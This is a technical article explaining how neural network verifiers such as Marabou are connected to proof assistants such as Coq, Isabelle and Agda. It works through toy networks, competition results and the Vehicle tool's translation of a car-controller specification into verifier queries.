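# Connecting neural network verifiers to interactive theorem provers, and keeping one representation of the network

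## What verifiers and proof assistants do, and why the network gets copied

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove, rather than test, that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in some range. Neural network verifiers take a network and a numerical property, and either prove the property or look for an input that violates it. In the older tradition of proof assistants, also called interactive theorem provers, a person writes definitions and proofs and a machine checks them. Proof assistants suit questions about a whole system over unlimited time, such as whether a car can ever leave the road. If a neural network steers the car, answering that question requires both kinds of tool, and their results must be about the same network.

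### A small network by hand

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, give every layer after the input a matrix of weights Wᵢ and a vector of biases Bᵢ. If Vᵢ₋₁ holds the values of one layer, the values of the next are

Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), with ReLU(x) = max(0, x) for each entry.

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. It leaves a positive number unchanged (the active case) and replaces a negative one with 0 (the inactive case). Many networks omit it on the last layer so that outputs can be negative. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a mathematical function from one list of real numbers to another.

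Katz and colleagues use a toy network with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output y. With all biases at 0, weights of 1 and −1 into the hidden nodes and weights of 1 and −1 out of them, the function is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For x = 3 the hidden nodes hold 3 and 0, so y = 3. For x = −2 they hold 0 and 2, so y = −2. The output always equals the input, which makes this network a convenient example because its correct behaviour is obvious.

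### How Marabou answers a query

A user might want to verify that a network's output y satisfies y < x + 0.25 for every input x between −1 and 1. Testing samples cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs. Marabou, an open-source verifier that began as a reimplementation of Reluplex, checks the property by contradiction. The user, or a tool acting for the user, first negates the property. The negation is that some x between −1 and 1 gives y ≥ x + 0.25. This condition and the network make up the query.

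To write the network as constraints, one introduces a variable for the value before each ReLU and another for the value after it:

- a = x and b = −x
- a′ = ReLU(a) and b′ = ReLU(b)
- y = a′ − b′
- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ x + 0.25

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, works very well for deciding whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. A ReLU becomes linear once we know whether a ≥ 0, in which case a′ = a, or a ≤ 0, in which case a′ = 0.

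The verifier therefore splits on the first ReLU. In the active case x ≥ 0, so b is negative or zero and b′ = 0. Then y = x, and the query requires x ≥ x + 0.25, which is impossible. In the inactive case x ≤ 0, so a′ = 0 and b′ = −x. Again y = x, which leads to the same contradiction. Both branches fail, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds for every input in the range. If the property had been y < 0.5, the active branch would have left y = x and x ≥ 0.5. Marabou could then return x = 0.7 as a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

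The second ReLU needed no split because the bounds on x had already determined its case. Verifying large networks is tractable only because this happens often. With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on all networks is unlikely to exist. They tested 45 prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU nodes. Their method, Reluplex, lets candidate solutions violate some ReLUs temporarily, repairs the violations during the simplex search, and splits only when repair fails. They used it to prove, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

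*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method has changed. At each stage of the search, Marabou now loosens the ReLUs into convex constraints and minimises a function that measures how badly the current candidate violates the exact ones. If the function reaches zero, the candidate is a real solution. Otherwise Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the function. At each new stage, it also propagates the input bounds through the network layer by layer, which narrows the range of each node and can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive without a split.

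For networks made of linear layers and ReLUs, this procedure is complete, meaning that given enough time it ends in either a counterexample or "unsatisfiable". In practice, it can also run out of time. Some other verifiers give up completeness for speed. They compute a region that is guaranteed to contain every possible output, and return "unknown" if that region is too loose to prove the property.

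A counterexample is a list of input numbers, so a user can check it by running the network on them. An answer of "unsatisfiable" gives the user nothing similar to check unless the verifier also writes a proof certificate, as Marabou can for some of its features.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best current evidence on how large a network verifiers can handle comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. It proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16. Some of those properties let only a single pixel vary, though others let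 every pixel vary.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. On image classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 80% of 200 cases. On another set of 60 cases, drawn from networks trained to be robust, it settled 63%. The organisers of both sets had excluded easy cases or sought out hard ones, so these percentages don't measure success rates on ordinary properties. On the small ACAS Xu networks, three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case, though some of those cases had originally taken days.

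None of this measures Marabou directly. Marabou did not compete in 2026, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not list it among the 2025 entrants. Wu and colleagues report that it ranked second overall in 2023, and first among the tools that did not use a graphics processor.

Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one result in the main track that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One early-stage tool accounted for 955 of these results, and its developer attributes part of its poor showing to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. The published totals do not separate false proofs from badly reported counterexamples, so they provide little evidence of how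 often verifiers claim to have proved something false. They do show that verifiers have bugs, as other large programs do, and that a careful user has to decide whether to trust their answers.

### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants handle trust differently. In Agda, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a proof is an expression in a typed programming language, and the expression's type is the statement it proves, so the machine checks the proof by checking the type. In Isabelle/HOL, a program can construct a theorem only by calling a fixed set of basic inference rules.

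Users rarely write such proofs in full detail. They use tactics and search procedures, which are long, complicated and may well have bugs. But whatever these procedures produce must pass through the kernel, the small part of the program that applies the basic rules. A bug outside the kernel will normally make a proof fail rather than let a false theorem through. So users only have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to study closely. This argument fits Rocq, Lean and Isabelle/HOL best. Agda has no separate small kernel, so its users rely on a larger type checker.

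The toy network is an easy exercise in a proof assistant. A person defines ReLU, states that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, splits on whether x is negative, and proves each case with algebra. The theorem covers every real number, not just those between −1 and 1. Proof assistants also support induction, so a theorem can cover every step of a run with no fixed end.

However, a person had to understand why the theorem was true. For a network with thousands of learned weights, there is usually no such reason to find, because the individual weights have no meaning that a person could base a proof on.

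A kernel also cannot check whether a definition matches the real-world object it is meant to describe. And if the user introduces a postulate, which is a name or statement accepted without definition or proof, the kernel checks only what follows from it.

### Splitting the proof in two

The strengths of the two tools suggest a division of labour. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the whole system as W(S(N)). N is the network, S is the conventional software that calls it, and W is a model of the physical world in which the software runs. The goal is a system property Φ(W(S(N))), for example that the car never leaves the road. They replace this goal with two others:

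ψ(N), and for all f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

Here ψ is a property of the network alone. In the car example, it limits the steering command for any pair of sensor readings within a certain range. The verifier proves ψ(N) using the actual weights. The proof assistant proves that Φ(W(S(f))) holds for any function f that satisfies ψ, so this proof doesn't use the weights. Substituting N for f then gives Φ(W(S(N))).

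Induction is most useful in the second half. Some automated tools analyse a network and its physical surroundings together by computing which states the system can reach. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the guarantees from such tools usually cover only a bounded stretch of time, and the tools slow down quickly as that stretch or the system grows. A proof by induction has no such limit, but somebody must find a ψ strong enough to imply Φ and weak enough for a real network to satisfy.

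Controllers often convert their inputs before passing them to the network. For example, a controller may receive a position in metres and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, therefore split the proof into three parts. The first shows that any controller with a suitable property in metres keeps the system safe. The second shows that a suitable property of the network on rescaled inputs implies the property in metres. The third shows that the trained network has that property on rescaled inputs. Neither tool is suited to the second part, because verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion code, and a property over thousands of rescaled inputs is infeasible to write by hand in a proof assistant. They call this problem the embedding gap.

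### Three copies of one network

The argument above used the letter N twice, as though it obviously meant the same thing each time. On a computer it does not.

Training frameworks usually export a finished network to a file, most often in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format. An ONNX file holds a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU, and the weights they use. Much of the format's appeal is that it is not tied to one training framework. The verification competition has required ONNX since 2021, and Wu and colleagues name it as Marabou's main network format.

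Marabou reads the file and builds its own variables and constraints, then simplifies them by merging variables that must be equal and removing constants. The result is a second copy of the network. Stating a theorem about the network in the proof assistant requires some definition of it there, which is a third copy. The verifier's theorem is about its constraints and the proof assistant's is about its definition, but the car runs the file. The conclusion about the car follows only if all three describe the same function.

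The copies can differ from the start. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, on an aircraft taxiing controller, had a property that related the network's outputs to its inputs. The query format of the time could not express this, so the proposers added connections that carry the inputs through to the output layer. The verified file was therefore no longer the original network. The arithmetic can also differ. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while the software that runs ONNX files rounds.

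Retraining is worse because it changes the network after the checking is finished. Suppose further training moves the last weight of the toy network from −1 to −0.7. At x = −1 the output is now −0.7, which is not below x + 0.25 = −0.75, so the property fails. A proof assistant that still has the old definition would accept the old proof, since the theorem remains true of the old network, even though that network is no longer in use.

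*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name for connecting verifiers to proof assistants. The paper lists this problem among five that any such connection has to solve.

Proof assistants represent a network as a function, which a user can apply, compose or apply twice in one formula, while verifiers represent it as a relation between input and output variables. To state that a larger input never gives a smaller output, the user of a proof assistant compares f(x) with f(x′). A verifier query needs two sets of variables for the same comparison, both tied to the same weights, and someone has to translate the formula into that form correctly.

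Scale is the most visible difficulty. Most proof assistants use excessive memory to represent even very small networks. According to the 2025 paper, the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, whereas VGG-16 has 138 million parameters.

Verifying a network can also take hours or days, while people who work in a proof assistant recheck their files constantly, often after changing a single line. Rerunning the verifier on each recheck would make interactive work impractical, so the software connecting the two has to store the verifier's answer and detect when it is out of date.

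A network trained only on data is very unlikely to satisfy ψ, so ψ has to influence training as well, and proof assistants are poorly suited to heavy numerical optimisation. According to Daggitt and colleagues (2025), developers usually write the specification three times, once each for the training framework, the verifier and the proof assistant, so the specification gets copied as the network does. They then judge informally whether the three versions mean the same thing.

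The remaining difficulty is maintainability, because retraining changes the network and every copy then has to be updated. No production team is likely to deploy a definition written in Agda, so the copy inside the proof assistant will always be the one that goes out of date. The 2022 paper proposes that there should only ever be one representation of the network, in a format that ordinary machine learning tools can use, and that training, verification and proof should all refer to it. Vehicle uses an ONNX file as this canonical representation. The proof assistant then has to prove theorems about a function defined in an external file.

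## Networks written directly into proof assistants

The most direct way to state a theorem about a network in a proof assistant is to write the network there as an ordinary definition, weights included. Several groups have done this, some before and some after Daggitt and colleagues proposed in 2022 to leave the network in an external file. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) describes MLCert, a system built in Coq, as Rocq was then called. *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) imports a trained digit classifier into Isabelle, and *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) documents the library that grew out of that work. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) focuses on activation functions such as ReLU. Desmartin and colleagues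 encoded networks in Imandra in 2022.

### Choosing a data structure

Coq accepts a recursive function only if it provably terminates. Evaluating a network stored as a graph might not terminate, since a graph can contain a loop. Bagnall and Stewart therefore define a network as a tree, which is either an input, a ReLU applied to a smaller tree, or a weighted sum of smaller trees. Each step of the evaluation moves to a smaller tree, so the evaluation has to stop. A network with ten outputs is ten trees that share their lower branches. The definition covers only the ReLU activation function, though they expect it would generalise.

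Trees are a clumsy way to store weights, so MLCert keeps the weights in a compact record with one table per layer. Each layer also has a shift and a scale, which let weights with very few bits cover a useful range. A Python script converts weights trained in TensorFlow into a Coq source file containing this record, and Coq then expands the record into trees.

Brucker and Stell model a network either as a directed graph of neurons, as in textbooks, or as a sequence of layers, which is closer to how TensorFlow stores it. They built two versions of the layered model. The version that uses lists runs faster and suits proofs about one concrete network, while the version that uses vectors and matrices suits theorems about the model in general. They prove that the two layered versions agree, and that the graph and layered models agree on every network that both can represent.

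The networks' weights come from TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript edition of TensorFlow, which exports a text file describing the structure and a binary file holding the weights and biases. An Isabelle command reads both files and generates the definitions. The importer recognises many activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax.

In the Coq model of Aleksandrov and Völlinger, a network is a list of layers whose types record their dimensions. If one layer produces three numbers and the next expects four, the definition fails to type-check. Types that depend on numbers can make later proofs awkward. LeanCert's *Verified Neural Network Propagation* avoids them by using plain lists, with a runtime check on dimensions and an extra hypothesis in each theorem. Aleksandrov and Völlinger also allow a layer to be any function that Coq can define on real vectors, so their model is much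 more general than MLCert's. They use real numbers rather than floating-point numbers because they want to reason about derivatives.

### Turning a network into pieces

Aleksandrov and Völlinger's main result is a procedure that converts a whole network into a single piecewise affine function, with a proof that the two agree. An affine function has the form Mx + b. A piecewise affine function uses different values of M and b in different regions, each defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. ReLU has two regions. Where x ≤ 0 its value is 0, and where −x ≤ 0 its value is x. Both regions include 0, so the user has to prove that the pieces give the same value where they overlap.

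Two operations build everything else. Concatenation makes a layer of n ReLUs out of n single ones, by pairing every region of the first with every region of the next, and so on. Composition feeds the output of one piecewise function into another. Suppose the first function computes y = Mx + b in some region, and the second has a region with the constraint c·y ≤ d. In terms of x, that constraint becomes

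(cᵀM)x ≤ d − c·b.

The combined region consists of the first function's constraints plus all the rewritten ones.

The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two ReLUs, so the procedure lists four regions. The function is y = x on both x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. The other two regions require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, so they contain only the point 0. Their formulas are y = 0 and y = 2x, which both give the correct value there. The procedure keeps these two regions even though they are redundant, and it also keeps any region that contains no points.

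The network is linear within each region, so a tactic such as Coq's lra, which decides questions of linear real arithmetic, could in principle settle a property region by region. Aleksandrov and Völlinger leave that step to future work. They also point out that their proof of agreement covers only inputs that lie in some region, so it would hold trivially for a function with no regions. Showing that the regions cover every input takes a separate proof.

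### A guarantee about accuracy

Bagnall and Stewart instead prove a statement about generalisation, which is how closely a network's accuracy on its training examples matches its accuracy on new examples from the same source.

Suppose the m training examples are independent draws from one distribution. For a network fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that its accuracy on the examples exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2ε²m). But training chooses the network after seeing the examples. To allow for this, one adds up the failure probabilities of all the networks that training could have chosen. If there are |H| of them, then

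Pr[true accuracy + ε < training accuracy] ≤ |H| · e^(−2ε²m).

|H| is finite because each weight has a fixed number of bits.

The test network classifies handwritten digits from the EMNIST data set. It has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, and 10 outputs, which makes 784 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 7,940 weights. With 2 bits per weight and 64 bits for the shifts and scales, |H| is 2 to the power 15,944. With 240,000 training examples, setting the right-hand side to one in a billion and solving for ε gives 0.152. The network scored 92.5% on its training data, so the guaranteed accuracy is about 77%.

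Increasing the precision to 16 bits per weight raised training accuracy to 95.8%, but it also raised ε to 0.429, which lowered the guarantee to 53%. Testing on 40,000 examples not used in training gives a much better bound. The factor |H| then disappears, ε is 0.016 for both networks, and the guarantees are 91% and 94%.

A safety proof usually needs a network property ψ that holds on every allowed input, so even the better figures would not be enough. A network with 94% accuracy could still make a dangerous mistake on the remaining inputs. Bagnall and Stewart have in mind a probabilistic system proof, for example one showing that a brake controller will very likely apply enough force. They state that the guarantee assumes new data come from the same distribution as the old, and that nobody has tampered with the training set.

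MLCert's proofs are checked in Coq, but they rely on postulates: two textbook inequalities from information theory, and the types and operations for vectors and floating-point numbers. The accuracy figures must also be trusted, because they come from outside the proof, from a Python script and a small piece of unverified code that feeds examples to the network.

### The sizes of the networks

Daggitt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recent work in Coq had handled networks of just 10 or 20 nodes. They cited MLCert and a paper by De Maria and colleagues on neuronal archetypes, which are small circuits of biological neurons and so a poor guide to trained networks. The figure is correct for MLCert if one counts only the nodes that compute something (10 hidden and 10 output), but the network has 804 nodes if one also counts inputs.

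In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network verified purely inside a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights. MLCert's 2019 network was already at least about that size, with 804 nodes and 7,940 weights. The difference between the 2022 and 2025 figures could therefore come entirely from how one counts, and doesn't show that these formalisations grew. Weights seem the better measure, because each one has to appear in the proof assistant. The size of Vehicle's advance also depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison. Its car controller has over 20,000 nodes, which is a thousand times 20 but only about 25 times MLCert's 804.

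Calling MLCert's network "verified" is also problematic because the generalisation theorem uses only the number of bits that the weights occupy, not their values. MLCert contains no proof that this network gives a particular output for a particular range of inputs. Aleksandrov and Völlinger prove no property of the concrete network in their paper, a single layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights, one of them zero. Brucker and Stell do prove safety and correctness properties of trained networks, in what they describe as a small case study. Their library's examples include a compass network and a classifier for lines on a grid.

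### Why larger networks are out of reach

A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden ReLUs and 10 outputs is tiny by machine learning standards, but it has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights and 110 biases.

Just writing down the weights creates a lot of work for a proof assistant. The standard libraries of Coq and Isabelle represent an exact whole number with one symbol per binary digit. A weight trained in 32-bit floating point has 24 significant bits, so 79,400 weights need roughly 1.9 million symbols, before counting exponents or the lists that hold them. The type checker has to process all of these. In an ordinary program, the same weights take up about 320 kilobytes, and their types aren't checked individually.

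To prove something about an output, a user often has to expand the network's definition into an expression over the inputs. Each output depends on 100 hidden nodes, and each hidden node depends on 784 inputs. Written out in full, the expressions for the ten outputs contain 785,000 multiplications, almost ten times the number of weights, because each one repeats the whole hidden layer. Each additional layer multiplies the repetition unless the proof assistant shares the common parts.

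Arithmetic on these expressions is slow too. Ordinary software rounds each product back to 24 bits, but exact arithmetic keeps every bit, so a product of two such numbers can take 48 bits, and multiplying by a weight in the next layer can bring it to 72. Coq's real numbers avoid long numerals but are designed for proofs rather than calculation, so even 2.7 × 2 + 1 = 6.4 needs a proof. MLCert avoids most of these problems by postulating its vectors and floating-point operations. Coq therefore cannot compute with them, and the network runs only after Coq has translated it into an ordinary programming language, OCaml or Haskell.

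The biggest problem is the number of ReLU cases. Each of the 100 ReLUs can be active or inactive, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion combinations per second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. The network has more inputs than hidden nodes, so the 100 rows of first-layer weights can be linearly independent. If they are, every combination occurs for some input, and cases can be ruled out only when the property restricts the inputs.

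Neural network verifiers use bounds that often let them avoid most ReLU case splits. A general-purpose tactic that splits on one ReLU after another lacks these bounds. The piecewise construction of Aleksandrov and Völlinger is even less practical, because it lists all 2¹⁰⁰ regions before a solver could start. Neither they nor Bagnall and Stewart publish checking times, so the exact network size each encoding could handle is unclear. Given the number of splits and regions, a faster computer would probably not raise these limits much.

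### What retraining costs

Suppose a team has proved that the toy network satisfies y < x + 0.25 for x between −1 and 1, in a proof that begins with the lemma y = x. Further training on new data then changes the last weight from −1 to −0.9.

The team exports the new weights and imports them into the proof assistant, replacing the old definition. The proof assistant then rechecks every file that depends on that definition. The lemma y = x fails, because at x = −1 the output is now −0.9. The property still holds, however, because y never exceeds x by more than 0.1 on this range. Somebody has to notice this, replace the lemma with y ≤ x + 0.1, and repair any other proof that used the original.

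If training had moved the weight to −0.7 instead, the property would have been false, and the team would have seen the same failed lemma. The team can't tell from a broken proof whether the property is false or only the proof needs repair. Rerunning a complete verifier would determine this without any manual repair. Repair is also much harder for a real network than in this example, because a proof might rely on bounds for hundreds of hidden nodes, and retraining can shift all of them at once. Changing the architecture makes repair harder still, since it alters the dimensions and possibly the types as well.

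Three projects automate the import, with different degrees of assurance. According to Aleksandrov and Völlinger, the Python script in Bagnall and Stewart's MLCert offers no guarantee of correctness, while Brucker and Stell's Isabelle import requires the user to establish correctness separately for each network. The user therefore has to repeat that check after each retraining. Aleksandrov and Völlinger's own converter, which comes from a bachelor's thesis by Gummersbach, reads ONNX files. Most of it is written in Coq, and its core functionality has a correctness proof.

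Automated import removes copying mistakes and much tedious work, but it doesn't reduce the rechecking or the repairs. It also can't ensure that anyone runs the import. MLCert's script writes a source file that stays the same until somebody runs the script again. In Isabelle, the import is a command within the theory, so rechecking the theory should reread the exported network, but only a person can confirm that the exported network is the one in the car.

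A team could instead deploy the network defined in Coq, making that copy the canonical representation. MLCert supports this because Coq can translate its definitions into executable code. Bagnall and Stewart also define the training procedure in Coq for the perceptron, a simple one-layer classifier. Larger networks are still trained in TensorFlow, so each new version has to be imported into Coq. The team would also have to trust Coq's translator and run its network outside the usual machine learning software.

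MLCert's generalisation theorem is an exception because it still applies after retraining. It holds for any training procedure and any values of the weights, so if the architecture and the number of bits stay the same, the user only has to measure the new accuracy. The script also generates the theorem for the specific network, along with its proof. The held-out version assumes that the network is independent of the held-out examples. A team violates this assumption if it retrains several times and keeps whichever network scores best on the same 40,000 examples.

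### Theorems about whole classes of networks

A proof that doesn't depend on particular weights still holds after the network is retrained. Encoding a network's structure is most useful for such proofs, since their theorems often can't be stated about a black box. In Vehicle, a user of the proof assistant can apply the network to an input but can't inspect its structure, so they can't count its weights and therefore can't state MLCert's bound.

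The agreement theorem of Aleksandrov and Völlinger is also a general result of this kind, since it covers every network built from piecewise affine layers. The library of Brucker and Stell has a long section on Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input. Bagnall and Stewart also discuss earlier work by Selsam, Liang and Dill, who used Lean to prove that a training program computes its gradients correctly.

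*Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (2025) proves in Isabelle/HOL that networks with sigmoidal activations can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval. This result, the universal approximation theorem, guarantees that a suitable network exists but not that training will find it.

Generalisation bounds have also improved, which was necessary because MLCert's bound is weak for larger networks. If its hidden layer had 100 nodes instead of 10, with the same 2-bit weights and training set, the formula would give ε ≈ 0.48, so even a network with perfect training accuracy would have a guarantee of only 52%. Bagnall and Stewart mention Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise, as a possible way to tighten some bounds, but they had not formalised it. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*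 (2025) formalises it in Lean.

Aleksandrov and Völlinger also suggest using these encodings as a fallback when automated proving fails. This seems optimistic for most networks, because the problems a verifier fails on tend to involve many ReLUs that its bounds cannot show to be active or inactive, and proof assistants handle those even less well. The suggestion is more plausible for a small network with an activation function that the verifier doesn't support, or with a property that its query language cannot express. A person could then use mathematical facts about the function that are unavailable to any linear solver.

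## Vehicle's car example: from one specification to Marabou queries

Vehicle is a small specification language with a compiler, which Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey, Komendantskaya and others have developed since 2022. A user writes one specification of what a network must do, and the compiler translates it for the training framework, the verifier and the proof assistant. Its standard example, a car in a cross-wind, is small enough to follow from the specification to the Marabou queries.

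### The car

The problem is a modified version of one that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while the wind blows across it, and only its sideways motion matters. Time passes in steps. The state at each step consists of the wind speed w, the car's position p relative to the centre line, its sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s, which all start at 0. The surroundings then supply two unpredictable numbers, a shift d in the wind and an error e in the sensor, and the state changes as follows:

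- w′ = w + d
- p′ = p + v + w′
- s′ = p′ + e
- v′ = v + c(s′, s)

The controller c is the neural network. It takes the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in velocity. It has no access to the wind speed or the true position.

Suppose the wind shifts by 1 in the first step and the sensor error is 0.25. Then w = 1, p = 1 and s = 1.25. If the controller returns −2.5, the velocity becomes −2.5. If the wind shifts by another 1 in the second step, then w = 2 and p = 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, so the car has moved back towards the centre even though the wind has strengthened.

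The system property is that the car never leaves the road, so |p| ≤ 3 at every step, as long as the wind never shifts by more than 1 and the sensor error never exceeds 0.25. The model puts no limit on the wind speed itself or on the car's velocity, a simplification that Daggitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2022. An induction in Agda reduces the system property to a property of the network alone:

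|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

The limit of 3.25 is half the road's width plus the largest sensor error. The expression 2x − y equals x + (x − y), which is where the next reading would be if the car repeated its last movement. The sum of this prediction and the controller's output must therefore lie between −1.25 and 1.25. If the readings are x = 3 and y = 2, the prediction is 4, and the controller must return a value between −5.25 and −2.75.

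The formula c(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies the property exactly, so this car doesn't need a neural network. The 2022 controller has three densely connected layers, a size that Daggitt and colleagues admit is "complete overkill". They say that adding waypoints to reach or regions to avoid would make the task more realistic. The controller would then need more inputs, but the theorem about staying on the road would be the same.

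### The specification

A Vehicle specification looks like a short functional program. The one below is adapted from Daggitt and colleagues (2025) and omits the types of the helper functions.

```
current  = 0
previous = 1

@network
controller : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

normalise x = [ (x ! current + 4) / 8 , (x ! previous + 4) / 8 ]

safeInput x  = -3.25 <= x ! current  <= 3.25 and
               -3.25 <= x ! previous <= 3.25

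safeOutput x = -1.25 < controller (normalise x) ! 0
                       + 2 * (x ! current) - (x ! previous) < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

A tensor is an array of numbers with fixed dimensions. Here the input is a list of two numbers and the output is a list of one. The exclamation mark looks up an entry, so `x ! current` is the current reading. The declaration marked `@network` gives only a name and a type, and the user supplies the ONNX file when running the compiler. The declaration marked `@property` is the statement to verify. The dimensions are part of the types, so the compiler can immediately reject a mistake such as `x ! 2`, which looks up an entry that doesn't exist because x has only entries 0 and 1.

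The limits in the specification are all in metres, but this controller takes inputs between 0 and 1, because networks tend to perform best on inputs scaled to a standard range. The function `normalise` converts positions between −4 and 4 metres to that range.

### From the specification to constraints

The compiler first reads the network's type from the ONNX file and compares it with the declared type. This check would reject a network with three inputs, but it would miss one trained with the two readings in the opposite order, because the type is the same. Only the verifier could then expose the mistake.

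The compiler then replaces every helper function with its definition and carries out whatever arithmetic it can. Programmers also call this step normalisation, although it has nothing to do with scaling inputs. In the 2022 version, the compiler also replaces the tensor x with a separate variable for each entry, here p₀ for the current reading and p₁ for the previous one. The property becomes a single formula:

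for all p₀ and p₁, if −3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p₁ ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < c((p₀ + 4)/8, (p₁ + 4)/8) + 2p₀ − p₁ < 1.25.

The 2022 paper prints the input bounds with their signs reversed at this stage, as 3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ −3.25. The Marabou queries in the same paper have the correct bounds, so this is probably a mistake in the text and not in the compiler. If the compiler reversed the bounds, every controller would count as safe, because no number satisfies them and Marabou would never find a counterexample.

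As with the toy network, Marabou needs the negated property, so the compiler turns the "for all" into a query for p₀ and p₁ within the bounds that make c(…) + 2p₀ − p₁ at most −1.25 or at least 1.25. A property that begins with "there exists" doesn't need negating, so a satisfying input shows that the property holds rather than being a counterexample.

The compiler also has to remove any conditionals. The car's specification has none, but a user might write `(if a then x else x + 2) ≥ 8`. The compiler moves the comparison into both branches, which gives `if a then x ≥ 8 else x + 2 ≥ 8`, and then replaces the conditional with the equivalent formula `(a and x ≥ 8) or (not a and x + 2 ≥ 8)`.

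All the constraints in a Marabou query must hold together, so the compiler has to remove every "or" by writing a separate query for each alternative. The car needs two queries, one for values of at most −1.25 and one for values of at least 1.25, and the property holds if Marabou finds both unsatisfiable. The number of queries can grow quickly. Ten two-way choices joined by "and" would give 1,024, though realistic specifications can need far fewer. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) describes a later version of the compiler, which turned all ten properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks into 42 queries in about half a second.

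### From a function to a relation

The formula still treats c as a function, while Marabou treats it as a relation between variables, here x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and y₀ for the output. The compiler therefore replaces the application of c with y₀ and adds equations for the inputs. The first of the car's two queries now contains

- x₀ = (p₀ + 4)/8 and x₁ = (p₁ + 4)/8
- −3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p₁ ≤ 3.25
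- y₀ + 2p₀ − p₁ ≤ −1.25

If a specification applies a network more than once, each application gets its own variables, and the verifier has to reason about another copy of the network. Many of these copies are unnecessary. For example, "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" applies f to a twice but needs only one copy. A second copy would double the number of ReLUs and so square the number of possible combinations of cases.

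In 2022, the compiler avoided this by looking for network applications that were written identically. The later version first eliminates the user's variables and then works out which network inputs must be equal, so it can also merge f(u) and f(v) if the specification states elsewhere that u = v. Some properties need two copies of the network, such as the property that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Marabou's query language couldn't express these in 2022, but VNN-LIB 2.0, a newer standard query language, can.

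### From metres to network inputs

The query still contains p₀ and p₁, but the query format allows variables only for the network's inputs and outputs. So the compiler solves the two equations for the user's variables:

p₀ = 8x₀ − 4 and p₁ = 8x₁ − 4.

Substituting the first into −3.25 ≤ p₀ ≤ 3.25 gives 0.75 ≤ 8x₀ ≤ 7.25, so x₀ must lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The same bounds apply to x₁. The expression y₀ + 2p₀ − p₁ becomes y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, and moving the 4 to the other side gives the finished queries:

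| | Input bounds | Constraint on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First query | 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 and 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 | y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 |
| Second query | the same | y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25 |

This is a small example of the embedding gap. A road engineer could check the 3.25 metres in the specification, but would have no reason to recognise 2.75 or 5.25 as limits on a car and could easily miss an error in them.

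Vehicle also converts counterexamples back to the units of the specification. Suppose Marabou satisfied the second query with x₀ = 0.875, x₁ = 0.75 and y₀ = −2. Vehicle would convert the inputs to readings of 3 and 2 metres. For these readings, the property requires an output between −5.25 and −2.75, so −2 violates it.

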